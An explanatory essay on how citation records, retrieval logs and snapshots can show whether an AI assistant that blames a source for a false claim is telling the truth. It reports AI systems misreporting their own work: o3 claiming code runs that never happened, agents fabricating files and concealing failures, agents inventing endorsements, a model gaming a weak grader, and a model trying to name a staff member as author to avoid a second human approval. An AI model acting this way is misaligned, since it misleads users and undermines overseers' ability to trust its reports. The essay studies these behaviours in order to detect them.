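# Citation and provenance requirements as a check on AI systems that blame their sources

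## What source-blaming is and which records can expose it

Source-blaming means answering a charge of falsehood by saying that the claim came from a source that proved unreliable. Journalists, witnesses and stock analysts do it, sometimes with good reason, because most of what anyone knows came from somebody else. An AI system that searches the web and reports what it finds can give the same answer. Whether that answer holds up depends on which pages the system opened, what they contained at the time and how the system used them in its reply. A listener who hears only the excuse knows none of this. Citation and provenance requirements are meant to make these facts available. A citation requirement obliges a system to name the source of each claim, and a provenance requirement obliges its operator to keep a record of how the claim was produced.

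In a hypothetical case, an investor asks an AI assistant about Norvane, a maker of commercial refrigerators. The assistant replies that Norvane recalled 40,000 units in March. There was no recall. When the investor objects, the assistant says that it took the story from a trade news site and that the site evidently got it wrong.

### Five histories behind the same excuse

The news site may never have published such an article, or it may have published one that the assistant never opened. Either case is an *unopened source*. If the assistant did open an article, but it was about warehouse inspections and didn't mention a recall, the article is a *misreported source*. If the article does announce a recall of 40,000 units, but the assistant would have made the claim anyway and found the article only to go with it, the article is an *unused source*.

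The assistant is less at fault in the last two histories. In one, a *poorly chosen source*, the article announced the recall and the assistant relied on it, although Norvane's own denial appeared two lines further down in the same search results. The excuse is then accurate but incomplete, because the assistant shares the blame. In the other, *honest reliance*, the article announced the recall, the assistant relied on it, and nothing available at the time contradicted it; the site published its correction a week later. The excuse is a good one only in this last history.

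Real incidents can combine these cases. An assistant that looks for support after making a claim may well settle on a disreputable site, so the source is badly chosen and also played no part in producing the claim. It helps to take the cases in the order given, because an investigator has to establish that an article contained a claim before asking whether the answer depended on it.

### Memory, retrieval and the records they leave

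A language model generates text a small piece at a time, calculating each piece from all of its input and its numerical parameters. Training adjusted those parameters until the model predicted a huge body of text well. When a model answers from memory, the content comes from the parameters alone. The model can reproduce a fact that appeared in thousands of training documents without having a stored link to any of them. If it then names a source, it generates the name the same way as the rest of its text, and the name may be wrong.

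With retrieval, software around the model first runs a search, fetches pages and places their text in the model's input next to the user's question. The model then writes its answer with that text available. Researchers call the task of answering a question together with a passage that supports the answer *attributed question answering*. The model still uses its memory during retrieval, because its parameters affect every word it writes. A model with the Norvane article in its input may therefore write a sentence that it would have written without the article, which is why unused sources need a separate category.

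A citation is a pointer from a claim to a source, such as a link, a title or a quoted passage. In many systems the model writes the pointer itself, so the citation is another claim that can be false. Checking it requires an *entailment test*, in which a person or a model judges whether one text makes another true. For example, "Norvane has begun inspecting units at two warehouses" does not entail that Norvane recalled anything, even though the subjects are close. A citation has *citation support* if the cited text entails the claim. *Citation faithfulness* is a stricter property that holds only if the answer in fact depended on the cited text. A model that produces the recall claim first and then attaches a suitable-looking article has engaged in *post-rationalization*, and its citation can have full support without being faithful.

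The software surrounding the model writes the *retrieval log*, which records what the system searched for, which pages it opened and what came back. Nothing the model says later can change the log, provided that the operator gives the model no way to write to it. The log should be kept with a *snapshot*, a stored copy of the source as it was when the AI read it, because news sites edit and delete their articles. Suppose the trade site quietly removed its recall story in April. A checker who visited the site in May would not find the story, and could easily conclude that the AI had invented a source it had honestly relied on.

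| Case | In the Norvane example | Record that separates it from the rest | What a checker would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened source | There is no article, or the assistant never opened it | Retrieval log | No entry for the page before the answer |
| Misreported source | The article is about inspections | Snapshot and entailment test | An opened page whose text does not support the claim |
| Unused source | The article announces a recall, but the assistant would have claimed one anyway | Repeat runs with the article removed or altered | The same claim, with or without the article |
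| Poorly chosen source | Norvane's denial was in the same search results | Complete search results and page warnings, saved at the time | A warning within the system's reach before it answered |
| Honest reliance | The correction came a week later | All of these together | An opened page that supports the claim and shaped the answer, with no earlier warning |

A checker can consult a stored log or snapshot months later. But no stored file can show whether the assistant would have made the claim anyway, so detecting an unused source requires an experiment on the system. Detecting a poorly chosen source requires a standard for what counts as a warning, and reasonable people will disagree about that standard. No record directly shows honest reliance, so a checker has to infer it by ruling out the other four cases, and the finding is only as reliable as the weakest record used. An operator that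 keeps only a log can identify unopened sources but cannot tell the remaining four cases apart.

### Why people accept the excuse

Part of the explanation is how much a speaker stakes on a statement. Someone who says "the shop has closed" vouches for the closure, while someone who says "somebody told me that the shop has closed" vouches only for having heard it. In *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability*, Mahr and Csibra (2021) measured how much believability speakers lose, and how much accountability they avoid, when they stake less in this way.

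Their first experiment had 427 participants after exclusions. Each read four short stories in which two speakers contradicted each other about a past event. In one story, a Boston Celtics fan who has missed a game asks two brothers how it went, and both say the team lost, but by different margins. Depending on the version, a speaker said he had seen the event, said somebody had told him about it, or stated it without giving a source. Participants rated how much they believed each speaker on a scale from 1 to 6. They then learned that the Celtics had won, and rated how much they blamed each brother for misleading them.

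Speakers who said "somebody told me" scored 1.73 points lower on belief and 1.54 points lower on blame than speakers who made a flat statement in the same story. Both effects are large, at about 0.8 and 0.7 of a standard deviation of the differences. Saying "I saw it" changed little compared with a flat statement. Blame rose by 0.23 points, and the 0.25-point rise in belief was not significant at the study's corrected threshold.

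Two further experiments, with 183 and 159 participants, examined why saying "I saw it" and stating something flatly produced such similar results. After rating the speakers, participants solved arithmetic problems and then took a surprise test on who had claimed what. When they misremembered the source of a flat statement, they mostly recalled it as "I saw it" (on average, 86 per cent of such errors in the second experiment and 82 per cent in the third). Listeners apparently assume that a flat statement about a particular event is based on first-hand knowledge, even when the speaker has not claimed any.

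The Norvane case differs in timing. The speakers in these stories mentioned their source while making the claim, and listeners blamed them less but also believed them less. The assistant stated the recall flatly and mentioned the news site only when challenged. If listeners treat a late mention of a source as they treat an early one, the assistant is believed as though it had vouched for the claim and later judged as leniently as though it had only passed on hearsay. Mahr and Csibra did not test this, since their study did not include excuses offered after the fact. They also did not test named sources. Their speakers cited an anonymous "somebody", and they point out that a specific source can be more credible than the speaker, as a doctor may know more about a patient's symptoms than the patient does. Citing a respectable news site might therefore shift some of the blame away from the speaker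 without making listeners believe the claim any less.

People already describe their sources in ways that suit themselves. Mahr and Csibra cite an experiment by Altay, Claidière and Mercier in which participants passed rumours along a chain and tended to credit them to "a friend of a friend". This attribution keeps a rumour believable without making any particular person answerable for it.

Other ways of weakening a statement seem to protect a speaker's reputation much less. Collins and Hahn (2019), in *We might be wrong, but we think that hedging doesn't protect your reputation*, tested hedges such as "I suspect that" and the fuller "I might be wrong, but I think". In four of their six experiments, participants rated a person's reliability before and after reading an implausible claim from that person, such as a clinical nurse specialist recommending valium as one of the best remedies for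 a severe cough. Ratings fell whether or not the speaker hedged. The pooled data from these four experiments were about six times more likely if hedging made no difference than if it did. Participants had noticed the hedges, since in the third experiment they rated the strength of "suspect" claims at 4.9 out of 10, against 7.7 for unhedged ones.

The sixth experiment comes closest to the situation of a challenged assistant, because its 204 participants learned that what the person had told them was wrong. On average, they rated the reliability of people who had made no claim at 77 out of 100. The average was 25 after a flat claim that proved false, 22 after "I suspect that" and 30 after "I might be wrong, but I think". The uncertainty ranges for the last three overlap, and Collins and Hahn see no clear evidence that hedging protected the speaker's reliability rating. They see at most a hint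 that the longer hedge does slightly better than the shorter one.

The two sets of results are compatible. "I suspect that" expresses doubt about a claim that remains the speaker's own, whereas "somebody told me" attributes the claim to another person. Mahr and Csibra use this difference to explain why their findings diverge from the earlier ones. The experiments also asked different questions. Someone can forgive a brother for passing on a wrong score and still not ask him for the score next time, so blame may drop while perceived reliability does not recover. The designs differed too, since Mahr and Csibra put two speakers side by side, which makes the wording of each stand out. Collins and Hahn suspect that hedges may need such a contrast to work, but an assistant's user normally hears only one account. How far the excuse protects an AI system is therefore an open empirical question, although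 the human results give a reason to expect some protection, more against blame than against loss of trust.

### How honest mistakes give cover to lies

The excuse works partly through sympathy and partly because it is often true. News sites do publish errors, and an assistant that relays the news faithfully will relay some of them. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) analyses a similar situation in finance. In its model, some people have private information about an asset and make public announcements that influence its price, which gives them both a motive and the means to distort what they announce. The paper extends a 1985 model of strategic communication by the economist Joel Sobel to private information that is noisy, meaning that it is sometimes wrong even when the announcer is honest. The noise makes it harder for the public to learn who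 is honest, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

Suppose an adviser receives a private signal that a share will rise or fall, and the signal is right 80 per cent of the time. An honest adviser always passes it on, so he is wrong 20 per cent of the time. A dishonest one reverses the signal 30 per cent of the time. His announcements are false when he passes on a wrong signal (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14) or reverses a right one (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24), which adds up to 38 per cent of cases. If a listener initially thinks the adviser is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, one false announcement should raise the estimated chance of dishonesty to 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.20), or about 66 per cent, which is not proof. If the next announcement is accurate, the estimate should fall to about 60 per cent.

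If the listener sees the signal afterwards, he can compare it with what the adviser announced. An honest adviser's announcements always match his signals, so the first mismatch shows that an adviser is dishonest. The listener's judgment no longer depends on being right about the share.

Applying this to AI systems is an inference from the economics. Benabou and Laroque draw a different practical lesson, that restrictions on trading by insiders may be needed where truthfulness is hard to verify. A retrieval log with snapshots instead addresses the difficulty of verification. In the Norvane case, the investor can use it to compare the assistant's claim with the article, so the general unreliability of trade news no longer excuses a claim that the article never contained.

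A dishonest assistant still has some cover, because an honest one can misread its source. Suppose that an honest adviser misreads his signal 5 per cent of the time, and a dishonest one misreads just as often on top of his deliberate reversals. Honest announcements then fail to match the signal in 5 per cent of cases and dishonest ones in 32 per cent. For a listener who starts at even odds, one mismatch raises the probability that the adviser is dishonest to about 86 per cent, well short of certainty. A liar's cover now depends on the assistant's own misreading rate, which testers can measure and developers can lower, rather than on the error rate of every site on the web. Comparing the claim with the cited article does not help when the assistant cites a source it did not use, because the article and the claim agree.

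### A false excuse and the intent to deceive

Suppose the log in the Norvane case confirms that the assistant never opened any article about a recall. Its excuse was then false, but that doesn't mean the assistant lied.

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that someone will believe it. A careless error is a false statement that more attention would have prevented, as when an assistant attributes a rival's recall to Norvane because both companies appear in one paragraph. A third possibility is a *confabulated explanation*, a plausible account of one's own conduct given without access to the real cause and without any aim to mislead. The term extends neurologists' use of "confabulation" for cases where patients with damaged memories fill the gaps with stories they believe. Language models can easily produce such explanations. When the investor asks where the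 recall story came from, the model writes new text based on the conversation so far. Unless the software puts the retrieval log into its input, the model may have nothing reliable to consult about how the earlier answer arose, and "a trade news site reported it" is a common answer to such a question. Testers have observed false accounts of this sort in actual systems, but the accounts alone seldom reveal whether they are lies, careless errors or confabulations.

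Knowing which of the five cases occurred does not establish which of these three explanations applies. An assistant that cites a source it never opened may be lying or confabulating, and the log will lack an entry for that source either way. An assistant may misreport a source through careless reading or deliberate distortion. It may also choose a poor source innocently, or because the source supports a particular answer.

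Some researchers try to avoid the question of intent by defining deception through its effects. In their survey *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) call a system's signal deceptive if it leads the receiver to act in a way that actually or potentially benefits the system, the action is reasonable given what the receiver believes, and that belief doesn't match the system's own. They distinguish this from hallucination, which they define as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source material, and from which the system gains nothing through the receiver's actions.

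By this standard, the assistant's excuse is more likely to be deception than the original error, because the excuse might keep the investor as a user, while the invented recall gained the assistant nothing obvious. But the third condition requires some fact about what the system believes, which brings back part of the old problem. Retrieval records can establish that the text of Norvane's denial was in the model's input when it wrote about a recall, but not whether the model in any sense took the denial to be true.

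Whether a false excuse comes from hallucination or deception determines what the assistant's operator should fix. The survey recommends better training data and model design against hallucination, and adversarial evaluation, causal testing and governance measures against deception. An operator that treats every false excuse as a lie will waste effort looking for motives in systems that misread their sources, but it will miss a system that has learned which excuses work if it treats them all as glitches. The investor doesn't need to know the cause, because if the log contains no such article, the assistant can no longer blame the news site for the error.

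## What AI systems say when asked where a claim came from

Developers and outside testers have repeatedly caught AI models giving false accounts of how they arrived at an answer. Most of these accounts concern the model's own work, such as code it says it ran or a file it says it downloaded, and only a few concern something another party wrote. The two kinds are closely related because in both the model names an origin that the user usually can't inspect.

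### Invented computers and invented tool results

In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. Across more than 1,000 conversations, Transluce found 71 in which o3 claimed to have run code on a computer outside ChatGPT. No such computer existed. When users pointed out that a result was wrong, o3 often stuck to its claim and added to it, for instance by saying it had miscopied a number. That excuse admits a small, human-sounding mistake but maintains the false claim that o3 ran the code. Transluce was looking for this behaviour, so its count doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

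OpenAI noted at the time of these tests that o3 made more claims overall than its predecessor o1, and so made both more accurate and more false ones. Later models do better on the specific fault. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its model Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), describes earlier Claude models making up tool results, such as database output, and presenting them as real. Mythos Preview instead told the user that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. It avoided inventing things in 84.8 per cent of tests where it lacked a needed tool, and in 93.8 per cent where the request relied on missing material. The best earlier Claude scores were 61.8 and 80.8 per cent.

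*Antigravity bug* (2026), a complaint on a Google developer forum, gives an example of this excuse. A user asked a coding assistant to change several files, and the assistant reported that it had made the changes and that the tests passed. The user found none of the new files on disk. When challenged, the assistant said that it had entered a "simulated success loop" and had mistaken a shadow copy of the file system for the real one. The user's checks confirm that the files were missing, but not the assistant's explanation, which it may have confabulated. One complaint is also not enough to tell how often this happens.

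### Agents that write their own source

A source that doesn't exist is easy to expose, but an *agent*, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps, can create the source it cites. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks in which something essential was broken or missing. The tasks came from fields such as medicine, law and economics, and no instruction encouraged the agent to lie.

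The researchers borrow the term *upward deception* from studies of employees who hide failures from their superiors. An agent meets their definition when its final report makes the task look successful although the record of its actions shows a failure. The definition doesn't include intent, and the researchers say the behaviour can arise without an aim to deceive.

| What was wrong | What the researchers counted | Average of 11 models | Lowest and highest |
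|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | Agent did not report the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1), 97.5% (Kimi-k2) |
| The file did not contain the information needed | Agent did not report the gap | 76.4% | 55% (Llama-3.1-405B), 90% (Kimi-k2) |
| The file was unreadable, and a similarly named one lay beside it | Agent used the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama-3.1-405B), 90% (GLM-4.5) |
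| The agent had no download tool | Agent fabricated the file | 22.3% | 5% (Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5), 42.5% (Kimi-k2) |
| The requested file did not exist online | Agent fabricated the file | 45% | 0% (GPT-5), 70% (Deepseek-v3.1-terminus) |

In the last two rows, the agent had to find a document on the web, save it under a given name and usually do some further work with it. The agents could not download anything, so some wrote the document themselves, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as if it were genuine. The count is lenient because a file with any hint that it was synthetic passed as honest. GPT-5 scored low under this rule because, although it often wrote a file too, it labelled the contents as synthetic. Guo and colleagues think OpenAI's specific training against deception probably explains the difference. GPT-5 also judged every report in the study, including its own.

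A fabricated file passes the most natural check on an agent's excuse. If a user asks where a figure came from, the agent can name the file, and the user can open it and find the figure there. The file would also pass an entailment test. But the agent's recorded actions show that it wrote the file and never downloaded it. The decoy tasks in the third row are more ordinary and closer to source misattribution. In just over half of them, on average, the agent took its numbers from one document and presented them as the contents of another.

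In some of the logs, the agent's own output is evidence against it. In one medical task, an agent searched for the dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner, and its program printed "Dose found: None". The agent then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation, even though the failed search was in its input.

Changing the instructions reduced the problem in follow-up tests on the three models that had shown it most clearly. Many tasks demanded a fixed answer format, such as a choice between options, which left little room for "I couldn't open the file". Removing this requirement cut GLM-4.5's rate of unreported failure from 87.5 to 52.5 per cent, and the other two models' rates by 22.5 and 40 points. Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything abnormal also helped, cutting the rate of deceptive reports on the file-reading tasks from 77.5 to 30 per cent for GLM-4.5 and from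 83.3 to 50 per cent for Kimi-k2. When the researchers removed the follow-up task, agents admitted failed downloads more often, but they fabricated files just as often or slightly more.

All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates describe an earlier generation. The study also has no data on excuses, because no one asked the agents where the numbers in their reports came from.

### Falsehoods in everyday work

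The AI Village is a long-running project in which AI agents, each with a computer and internet access, pursue open-ended goals together. Its record is less controlled than a benchmark, but nobody designed the situations to provoke falsehoods. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes four Claude agents that tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained false statements, and most went to invented addresses, so only a few dozen reached anyone.

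One series of false claims began with a real source. The agents had built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the charity Heifer International rejected it in two separate replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly understood the rejection it had received itself, but later wrote that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally.

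Opus could have said that a colleague misled it, and that would have been partly true. But its memory file held Sonnet's claim alongside a note of the rejection, which contradicted it. The second batch of emails, which promoted a puzzle game, weakens the excuse further. No colleague had given the agents a misleading claim beforehand, yet they still began to invent users and endorsements, mostly after five to ten emails. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials from teachers.

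OpenAI's o3 arrived at false claims in a different way. It tended to fill gaps with plausible placeholders, such as a made-up account name, and record them in its memory. Tekofsky suspects the software lost the note that the name was invented when it later condensed that memory. If so, o3 would afterwards have read its own invention as a stored fact, and could sincerely have cited its notes when asked for a source.

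Tekofsky declines to call any of this lying. The project had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each, and she reports no case in which an agent wrote in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then did so. She grants that the falsehoods were self-serving and that the models seemingly should have known better. Gemini 2.5 Pro most clearly blamed something outside itself, attributing its failures to software bugs when it was pressing the wrong buttons. She nonetheless rates it the most honest agent in the village, because its emails were accurate and it seemed genuinely confused about the bugs.

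Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, covers a sample of 886 everyday uses by Anthropic staff. (A system card is the safety and capability report that a developer releases with a model.) In 41 of these uses, or 4.6 per cent, the model stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't, and in 3 it invented details it had never observed. These figures need some caution because Claude itself identified the problem cases, and it may have missed errors that were as convincing to it as to the model that made them.

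In one published example, staff were investigating a fault that followed a software release, and the model listed an alert as part of the fault. It had taken this from a *subagent*, a second copy of the model that it had sent to do part of the job. A user doubted the claim, and the timestamps showed that the alert had gone off about three and a half minutes before the release took effect. The model said the mistake came from the subagent's report, but that failing to check the timing was its own error. An honest answer about a badly checked source should contain roughly that information.

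In another case, Anthropic's rules required two human approvals for a code change written by an AI, and the model tried to record a staff member as the author so that one approval would be enough. It was following a note it had written earlier in its own memory file. A permission check stopped the attempt. An agent that can edit the record of who produced something may therefore falsify it for convenience, even when no one has accused it of anything.

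The problem continued in Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 5. In July 2026 Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

### A model that blamed itself

The most recent evidence comes from an audit, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), which also includes one striking conversation. Sánchez wrote a fictional archive of financial documents and asked six models 41 questions about it, three times each. Models received only the documents that held the answer in the clean condition, and had to find them in the full archive in the buried condition. Each answer had to include a confidence score and a list of the files used as evidence.

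Accuracy ranged from 82.9 to 89.4 per cent in the clean condition and from 67.5 to 80.5 per cent in the buried one. All six models scored lower on buried evidence, by 4 to 18 points. Sánchez then found two faulty questions. Without them, the drop clearly exceeds chance for only two models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro. The automatic grader had also rejected some correct answers because of their wording.

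The models' confidence was a poor guide to error. In the buried condition, they gave 72 per cent of their wrong answers a confidence of 80 or more out of 100, though that share falls to about half under a provisional regrading. The test doesn't show whether a model that answered wrongly had missed the right document, misread it or combined it badly with another, and Sánchez doesn't claim that it does. He wants each claim to come with a *receipt*, his term for a citation that a third party can check against a stored file.

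The conversation took place on 3 September 2026, while Sánchez was preparing the paper with help from Claude Fable 5, one of the six models. Fable 5 gave him accurate tables from his result files. In the same session it misdescribed what one of his programs did, told him the paper had no test of long chains of evidence, and based an analysis of likely criticisms on a study design it hadn't checked. Nothing in its tone distinguished these claims from the tables. Fable 5 conceded that "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine" after Sánchez noticed inconsistencies and went to the original documents.

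Fable 5 could have blamed Sánchez's files, which it had been reading all along, but it didn't. This is only one conversation, and the admission came only after he had checked. Fable 5 said that these were not errors of memory and that it had invented the statements "to sound complete". That explanation deserves as much suspicion as an excuse would, because a model can confabulate a guilty motive as easily as an innocent one, and the files show only that the claims were false, not why the model made them.

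### The measurement nobody here has made

None of these studies measures how often a model falsely blames a source it has retrieved. They count false reports, fabricated files and unsupported guesses, and they record a few excuses, mostly about software or the model's own slips. Measuring that rate would require a different experiment. The tester would collect false answers from a model whose retrieved pages had been saved. Some of those pages would contain the error and others would not. The tester would then ask the model where each error came from and compare how often it blamed a page in the two groups. If the rates were equal, the model's blaming a page would be no evidence that the page contained the error.

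According to the blog dave-engineer.pages.dev (2025), Anthropic's testers told Claude Opus 4.5 that users wouldn't see its search results, then planted fake ones. The model showed some instances of "lying by omission" about Anthropic. This test met one of the requirements, because the testers knew exactly what the model had been shown and could tell that it was holding something back. But the fault was an omission, and no one asked the model to account for an error.

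### Training a model to confess

Developers have also tried to make the model's own account more truthful. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early attempt with a version of its model GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, it receives a hidden instruction to write a confession, in which it lists every instruction the answer should have followed, reports whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. During training, a separate grader rewards the confession for honesty alone. The confession never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a fault.

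In OpenAI's example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It got the word counts wrong but still printed "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which is a small piece of fabricated evidence. Its confession acknowledged that the counts were wrong.

Averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. The share of violations that went unconfessed is higher, because the total includes cases where the model did nothing wrong. It would be about 9 per cent if the model broke instructions in half of all cases, and 44 per cent if it did so in a tenth. OpenAI says that nearly all the failures to confess came from confusion, for instance when the model hadn't noticed its mistake. It calls the work a proof of concept.

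In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader that the model could fool to score both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the grader with its answers, but its confessions grew more accurate until it admitted nearly all its failures. OpenAI suggests this happened because telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a coherent story that will satisfy the grader.

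That explanation may be weakest for questions about sources. A model can easily invent an answer like "A trade news site reported it," and a grader without the retrieval log has nothing to check it against. Confusion is also a problem, because a model can hardly confess that it would have made the same claim without the cited article if it has no way of knowing this.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training changes the same parameters the model uses for its ordinary work, so it could in theory make that work worse. Its method instead puts an honest persona into a small add-on that stays switched off while the model writes its main answer. Anthropic compared several techniques in 2025 and got the best results from training on general examples that discourage deception and from prompts that encourage honesty.

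A confession also depends on what the model was told to do. If a user asks only for news about Norvane, the model breaks no instruction by citing an article it never opened, unless the grader interprets the request as forbidding that. If the model is explicitly told to cite only pages it has opened, it can confess whether it followed that rule, and the grader can check the confession against the log.

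## Writing a citation requirement that fixes the account in advance

An assistant that names its source only when challenged can pick one to suit the accusation. A citation requirement prevents this by making the assistant commit to a source when it makes the claim. The resulting *citation record* needs five fields, each of which rules out a different excuse. The complete record below is for a case in which a trade site did publish the Norvane recall story and the assistant did read it.

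| Field | Entry for the Norvane claim | Excuse it closes off |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Norvane recalled 40,000 of its commercial refrigerators in March 2026 | "I meant something narrower than that" |
| Exact passage | "Norvane is recalling 40,000 of its commercial refrigerators" | "It was somewhere in the article" |
| Address and time of reading | The article's full address, opened on 12 March at 09:14; answer written at 09:15 | "I saw it on some trade site" |
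| Snapshot | Stored copy of the page, with a fingerprint of the file | "The site must have changed the article" |
| Confidence in the source | 60 out of 100: a single trade site, and no notice from Norvane | "I never thought much of that site" |

### What each field has to contain

The first field should hold one claim, small enough to be true or false as a whole. Suppose the assistant writes that Norvane recalled 40,000 units because of a faulty compressor, and puts two links at the end of the sentence. If the compressor turns out to be fine, the assistant can blame either page. *PaperTrail* (2026), which describes a tool for checking AI answers about scholarly papers, lists errors in combining sources among the familiar failures of such coarse citations.

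The claim also has to specify what each number in it refers to. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) put 540 questions about US company filings to three current models. One question asked how many shares in the games publisher Take-Two the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number appears in a filing, but it is the holding of one firm in the group, and the whole group held 2,854,645 shares. If the record contains only "256 shares", the assistant can later say that it meant the single firm.

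Zhu and colleagues check separately whether a number matches its source and whether the claim attaches that number to the right entity, concept, period, unit and scope. Depending on the model, 67.5 to 81.8 per cent of failing claims passed the first check and failed the second. These errors don't require intent to deceive. Some arose because the models never received the evidence they needed. In a trial with standard search queries, the search tool found all of that evidence for only 57 per cent of questions.

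Quoting the exact passage saves the reader work. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues note in *Attribute First, then Generate* that citations often point to whole documents or paragraphs, which leaves users with a lot to verify. A program can also easily search the snapshot for the quoted words and catch an invented quotation without judging what it means. Some claims, such as a total added up from three filings, need several passages. For these, *NumTrace* records the formula and a passage for each number in it.

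The software should fill in the address, the time and the snapshot, because a time written by the model is another unverified claim. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file's contents, so it no longer matches if anyone alters the file. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) describes a business system that stores fingerprints of both the original file and the text extracted from it. Code outside the model in that system also decides which statements the model may assert as fact, and allows only single statements tied to a registered source and a particular company.

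Sánchez's audit showed that the confidence score is less useful as a forecast. But the score and the reason beside it commit the assistant to a view of the source before anyone knows whether the source was right, which matters most when the source was poorly chosen. An assistant could protect itself by scoring every source low, so testers should compare the scores with how often the sources prove correct.

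### The same record with two fields missing

Without the passage and the snapshot, the record would still look respectable, with a precise claim, a full address, a time and a score. Suppose the article was only about warehouse inspections, and the site deleted it in April. When the investor complains in May, the assistant says that the article announced a recall and that the site has since withdrawn it. A checker with the snapshot could see that the article was about inspections, but a checker without it can't tell whether the assistant misreported the article or relied on it honestly. Restoring the passage alone would help little, because the model could have made up the quotation.

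A software fault can drop required fields, so missing fields don't show that anyone meant to evade the rule. A program can check for gaps before the answer reaches the user, though a complete record can still support a false claim. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses this kind of check on claims that pass from one agent to another. A record counts as complete only if it passes five tests, including that the claim isn't blank and that the source and evidence match what the agent received.

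The rule also has to specify what happens when a record fails. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system that applies legislation to individual cases. Normally, the model cites a tagged clause and the software looks up the clause's exact words. If the model gives no citation or an invalid one, the software searches for a passage with a similar meaning, which the model may not have used. A system meant to settle disputes should either return the answer to the model or label the passage as a substitute.

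### When a source supports a claim

Rashkin and colleagues (2021) supplied a widely used standard, *attributable to identified sources*. A statement meets it if an identified source supports everything the statement conveys. Human raters first decide whether they can understand the whole statement in context. "It recalled 40,000 of them" fails this step unless the conversation makes clear which company and product it means. If the statement passes, the raters decide whether the source supports all of it.

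Under this standard, raters don't have to decide whether the statement is true. A false article about a Norvane recall still fully supports the claim that Norvane recalled its refrigerators. The standard suits disputes about blame because it separates the assistant's errors from the publisher's.

Raters can still disagree about what counts as full support. In *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering*, Muller, Wieting and colleagues (2023) give the example of a badly worded question, "How many countries are there in the United States of America?", with the answer 50. English-speaking raters accepted a passage that calls the United States "a country composed of 50 states" as support, but Telugu-speaking raters, who saw the example in translation, did not. The researchers suspect the English-speaking raters understood what the question was meant to ask. They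 used three raters per example and took the majority view, which would also be sensible in a disputed case. Programs can also score support automatically, but they make errors too.

### Reading first or answering first

A record is easier to trust if the system read the source before it answered. In *Attributed Question Answering*, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) compared three designs that differ on this point. For each question, the systems returned a short answer and a supporting paragraph from a stored copy of Wikipedia.

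In the *retrieve-then-read* design, the system searches with the question alone, and a model then writes an answer from what the search found. In *post-hoc retrieval*, a model first answers from memory. The software then searches with the question and answer together and cites the highest-ranked passage that contains the answer. In *LLM-as-retriever*, the model generates an answer and the address of a Wikipedia page from memory, and the software picks the best-matching paragraph on that page.

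Five raters used the two-step procedure to judge the best system of each design on 1,000 questions. The models date from 2022, so the scores are now of historical interest.

| Design | Answers that raters found attributable | Answers that matched the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve-then-read | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| Post-hoc retrieval | 55.6% | 49.5% |
| LLM-as-retriever | 46.0% | 50.1% |

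The two columns rank the designs in opposite orders. The last two designs relied on a model with 540 billion parameters, which had memorized many answers but was worse at helping the software find passages that supported them. Matching answers against a reference is also a crude test, because it rejects correct answers that are worded differently.

Post-hoc retrieval encourages post-rationalization because the system looks for a passage that agrees with an answer it already has. If the passage contains the same error, the assistant can blame Wikipedia for a mistake that came from its own memory. LLM-as-retriever has a further weakness, since the model names a page it hasn't opened. The time of reading reveals both designs because it is later than the time of the answer.

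A system can read a source before answering and still not base its answer on it. Muller and colleagues studied a retrieve-then-read system in five languages. Among answers that exactly matched the reference, the retrieved passages did not support 7 per cent in Telugu and 47 per cent in Japanese, although the model had those passages in its input. The model may have remembered the unsupported answers from training. The timestamps in a record can therefore be in the right order even when the system didn't use the source.

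There is also a case for adding citations afterwards. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared methods that cite while writing with methods that add or check citations after drafting, in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*. Human raters found every claim properly backed in 78 per cent of outputs from the second group, against 69 per cent from the first. They found invented or out-of-collection citations in 37 per cent, against 41 per cent. The researchers recommend later citation as the default for high-stakes uses.

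Those ratings measure citation support, not faithfulness. A citation added later may well be more useful to a reader who wants to confirm a fact, but someone deciding whether to blame the source needs to know what the system had read beforehand. An operator can meet both needs by labelling later citations as corroboration and recording them separately.

### Auditing a long report claim by claim

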